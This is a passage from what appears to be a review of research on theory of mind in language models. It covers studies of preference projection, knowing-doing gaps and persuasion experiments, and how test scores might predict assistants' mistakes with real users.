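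Hu and colleagues point out that turning a scene into text can cause failures too, because readers assume that a writer mentions things for a reason. If a story says that Sam can't smell or taste what is in a transparent bag, a reader may conclude that she will have to trust the label. Someone watching the scene would not think about her sense of smell. Likewise, a reader of Ayaka's story may take the sentence about how much "you" enjoy cookies as a hint.

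Changing a story to make shortcuts less effective also tends to make it harder to follow. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did worse on altered false-belief stories, although models did much worse still. They recommend that testers list the extra demands a question makes, add control questions for those demands, and give people the same test.

Such failures still matter to users, who don't care why the assistant bought the wrong thing. Hu and colleagues accept that a strict test makes sense for a product that could harm people. Testers should therefore remove obstacles if they want to know what a model understands, but keep the ones shoppers will create if they are deciding whether to trust it with someone's shopping. Hardly any shopper will demand a single-letter answer without reasoning, so that rule is of little use for either purpose.

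### Does it matter how the model gets its answers?

According to Hu and colleagues, researchers disagree about theory of mind in models partly because some ask whether models give the same answers as people, while others ask whether models compute those answers in the same way. Hu and colleagues favour the second question because nobody can test every situation in which the ability might matter.

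There are several accounts of how people work out what others think or want. People may reason backwards from a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, simulate the other person with their own decision-making, or infer mental states directly from visible signs. A model that simulates the user starts with its own preferences and has to replace them with the user's, so it will project its own preferences onto the user if it replaces them incompletely. A model that infers directly from the word "delicious" that the user wants broccoli makes other mistakes, but its own preferences have less opportunity to interfere. The two models could get the same test score and still pose different risks.

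Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, disagree that the method matters. They define an ability by the problem it solves, and think a model can have a useful theory of mind without explicitly representing other minds. They object that most tests measure only literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do. They want tests of functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to others.

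*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) takes a third position, that a language model can have a theory of mind without reasoning as people do, but only if it has a single causal model of how mental states lead to actions. The language model's predictions of people's actions should then follow systematically from what those people believe and want, hold up in different settings, and fit its explanations of what people have already done.

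In one test, GPT-4o read about a man standing next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each container held apples, oranges or both. The text gave the man's tastes and what he believed was in each container, and GPT-4o predicted which one he would open. Across all 243 combinations, its predictions best matched a human-like rule, under which he walks to the basket only if he thinks the box holds nothing he likes. Simpler rules, such as always choosing the nearer container, matched less well.

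The researchers then replaced the containers with films starting in 5 and 90 minutes, and the fruits with two genres, action and romance. Each combination had an exact counterpart in the fruit version, so GPT-4o's answers should have matched across the two versions.

| What GPT-4o had to work out | Correlation between the two versions |
|---|---|
| What the person believes | 0.78 |
| What the person will do | 0.48 |
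| What the person believes and likes | 0.39 |
| What the person likes | 0.18 |

The match was worst for desires. But the two versions may be less equivalent than they look, because an 85-minute wait at a film festival could be pleasant, while a walk across a room for fruit is only a nuisance. Without human answers to both versions, it is hard to know how closely the answers should match.

Muchovej and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4o's explanations fitted its predictions. They used Bayes' rule to calculate what it should infer from an action, given its own predictions, and compared this with what it did infer. An earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (2025), reports that for the film story, the calculated and actual inferences correlated at 0.57 for desires, 0.03 for beliefs and 0.13 for both together. In a more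 lenient check, GPT-4o only had to predict the action from the mental state it had inferred, which it did 81 to 89 per cent of the time.

The researchers' conclusion that GPT-4o's predictions and inferences are unrelated is too strong. If the predictions followed the human-like rule, random inferences would pass the lenient check only about half the time. A perfect score is also an unfair standard, because some of the questions have no good answer. For example, if a man thinks that both containers hold only apples and still walks to the basket, none of the available tastes explains his choice. The results better support the narrower conclusion that GPT-4o's explanations fitted its predictions loosely and its inferences about desires barely carried over to a new setting.

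The researchers tested only GPT-4o, in November 2024, and it answered without reasoning first. They expect similar results from other models, but reasoning might well make a model more consistent. Their method also needs the probability of each answer, which some companies don't provide.

Whether to side with Riemer or Muchovej depends on how far one wants to generalise. Testing an assistant on hotel descriptions is enough if it will only write hotel descriptions. But if it will also plan holidays and choose presents, a model that infers tastes consistently is a safer choice than one that has passed a single kind of test.

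### Models that know but do not act

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* uses the term "knowing-doing gap" for the difference between predicting others correctly and acting on the prediction. Riemer and colleagues demonstrated it with 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent who always makes the same move. A win earns one point and a loss costs one. The best strategy wins every round, so a player who moves at random averages one point per round less than the maximum. The table shows how far each player fell short.

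| Player | Correct predictions | Points lost per round | Points lost if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| A simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

Llama 2 correctly predicted its opponent's moves but still played almost at random. Some of this predictive ability may have been superficial, since "Rock" is the obvious way to continue a text in which "Rock" has appeared fifty times. Mixtral's accuracy fell to 59.6 per cent when it had to give its prediction in answer to a question, and to 33.5 per cent, which is no better than guessing, when it reasoned step by step. Choosing the right reply was a separate difficulty, as Llama 3 70B still lost 0.24 points per round when the prompt included the opponent's next move.

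The DeepSeek model, which reasons before answering, reversed the pattern. It played almost perfectly but often predicted the opponent's move wrongly. So a model's wrong statement about someone doesn't prove that it will treat that person wrongly. But reasoning didn't solve the problem in general. The same model lost 0.91 points per round to an opponent who responded to its moves, although it did well with such a partner in a coordination game.

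*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap using 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary takes it to the supermarket cashier. The model answers three questions: whether Mary knows about the mould, whether she will pay or report it, and, given that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
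|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Scores far below 50 per cent suggest that the models projected their knowledge, rather than their tastes, onto Mary and judged her as if she knew what they knew. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and GPT-4o reasoned that her neighbour would keep away because of the snake. Whether Mary acted reasonably is partly ambiguous, since buying mouldy crisps is a bad outcome whatever she knew. Many models also did badly when asked what she will do, a question without this ambiguity.

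Reminding Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about what the character knew raised its score from 67 to 97 per cent on actions and from 25 to 84 per cent on judgements. GPT-4o's score on judgements reached only 42 per cent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped Claude less than the reminder.

GPT-5 is the newest leading model in these experiments, and it did worse than the older o1-preview on both harder questions. Stronger models have come out since and may do better. But some models from 2026 still have trouble acting on preferences they have recognised, like the model that picked the right reply for the coffee drinker but wrote a wrong one itself.

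### Persuading and guiding others

Answering a question about Mary is a different task from interacting with her. In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) asked people and models to persuade a simulated person, the target, to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things that the target may like or dislike, such as the speed of AI development. The target doesn't know four of the nine effects. It will choose the persuader's proposal if it learns the right two of those four, but not if it learns all four or none. It answers questions truthfully but never volunteers information.

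When persuaders had to ask what the target knew and wanted, people succeeded 29 per cent of the time and o1-preview 18 per cent. The model's result was not clearly better than the 10 per cent that the researchers allowed for chance. When persuaders could see this information on the screen, o1-preview succeeded 78 per cent of the time and people 22 per cent. The model could plan well once it knew the target's preferences, but it had trouble finding them out and using them when it had to ask.

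In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with the newer model o3 and then replaced the simulated target with real people. Some of them played a role with assigned values, and others used their own.

| Target | People, having to ask | o3, having to ask | People, shown the answers | o3, shown the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
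| Simulated | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own values | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

Against the simulated target, o3 asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts, including ones that hurt its case. With real people, it asked almost no questions but did at least as well as human persuaders. Its advantage over them was statistically clear only when it could see the answers, and it played only 23 and 18 games against people with their own values. Real targets volunteered information, and they may have gone along with the persuader when they had nothing to lose.

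Neither result measures understanding alone. The researchers acknowledge that the 6 per cent could partly reflect poor planning over several steps or an unusually unhelpful partner. The 94 per cent could reflect rhetoric, so a developer who judged an assistant by how often users end up agreeing with its recommendations could give a high score to a model that never found out what they wanted.

*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models, which process images as well as text. Each model controlled two characters in a virtual room with two boxes. One character knew which box held a reward and had to guide or mislead the other by moving, looking, changing facial expression and occasionally speaking. Telling the informed character to take the other's beliefs into account had no reliable effect. One model, InternVL 14B, gave clear signals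 when meant to help, but the character receiving them did not reliably respond. The researchers' hybrid system, which has a separate module for others' beliefs, succeeded in all conditions.

The experiment does not show what the models had understood, although the paper's title suggests that they had beliefs they did not act on. The prompt supplied much of the information about beliefs, and the scores covered only signals and choices. Some models may have been bad at steering a character. Three mostly failed to move it to either box, and another gave better signals when the researchers removed the images. All 11 were open models with at most 15 billion parameters, and no people played the game for comparison. This is much weaker evidence of a gap between knowing and acting than the stories about Mary provide.

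### Why children's ages do not carry over

Wellman and Liu's tasks form a scale, on which a child who passes a harder task has usually passed the easier ones too. In *CogToM*, some models inverted this order, doing well on hidden emotions and badly on Ayaka's story. A tester therefore has to measure each ability separately, and can't skip the broccoli task even for a model that understands hidden emotions.

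There is little reason to expect language models to learn about desires and beliefs in the same order as children. Children can deal with other people's wishes long before they can follow a story about a mistaken belief, whereas a model's training text can mix picture books with spy novels. Models can still learn some skills before others. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Kouwenhoven and colleagues in which the open model OLMo 2 learned grammar much earlier than it learned to pass false-belief tests.

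Even when a model clearly learns some abilities before others, that order may come from the order of its training data, as *The potential -- and the pitfalls -- of using pre-trained language models* (2025) warns. Training the same model again on the same text in a different order could test this. *CogToM* tested models only after training had finished, so its results show which tasks the models do poorly on, but not which abilities they acquired first.

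The inversion also doesn't show that models lack a real understanding of desires. Tong and colleagues relate it to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find effortless, such as perception, can be hard for machines. This may fit the puzzles about what someone else sees, but not Ayaka's story, which spells out her reactions. A simpler explanation is that her story contains a tempting wrong answer, the cookies. Researchers could test this by reading both kinds of story aloud to children. If the children also found Ayaka's story harder, the inversion would come from how the tasks were written.

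### Do the scores predict mistakes with users?

A test of projection would be most useful if its scores predicted which models project with real users. Nobody has run the full test, so nobody knows whether they do. In the persuasion experiments, o3 did far worse than people at persuading a simulated target but at least as well as people at persuading real ones, so results from a simulated test may not hold with real users.

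To find out whether test results predict behaviour in ordinary use, researchers could give 20 assistants the conflict trials and calculate how strongly each one's errors lean towards its own favourite. People would then record what they like and use the assistants for ordinary writing and planning. Judges who didn't know which model had written each reply would count how often replies matched the model's favourite and went against the user's taste. With 20 assistants, the correlation between the two measures would have to exceed about 0.44 to be distinguishable from chance.

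A high correlation could still mean only that weak models do badly at everything. The researchers would need to check that the score predicts errors towards the model's own favourite better than it predicts other errors. They could also check whether a single assistant fails real users on the same preferences it got wrong in the test.

Until someone does this, the conclusions in the table apply to behaviour in the test.

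| Result | What one may conclude about the assistant | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| It passes stories that state everybody's tastes | It can keep track of who likes what in a text | Conflict trials against a preference it has shown itself |
| It does equally well on matching and conflict trials | It can follow evidence about a user in this format | Two users with opposite tastes, new subjects and tasks it has to carry out |
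| It fails conflict trials, with errors spread evenly | It has trouble with the evidence, and there is no sign of projection | Whether it can describe the user's taste, and whether reasoning helps |
| Its errors lean towards its own favourite | It may be projecting or following a popular default | The same users with models that have the opposite favourite |
| It names the user's taste but writes in its own style | It has the information and does not apply it, or can't write that way | A direct request for the style, then a reminder of the user's taste |
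| It serves the user well but describes her taste wrongly | It may have a useful habit that does not depend on what it says about her | A situation in which the habit would give the wrong result |
| It fails when it must answer at once and passes when it can reason | It can work out the answer but does not do so immediately | The setting in which people will actually use it |
| It passes tasks that children master late and fails early ones | It finds the early tasks harder, which is no measure of its "age" | Versions with equally tempting wrong answers, which children also take |
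| Its errors in the test match its errors with real users | The test can help predict whom it will serve badly | Whether the match holds for new users and after the next update |
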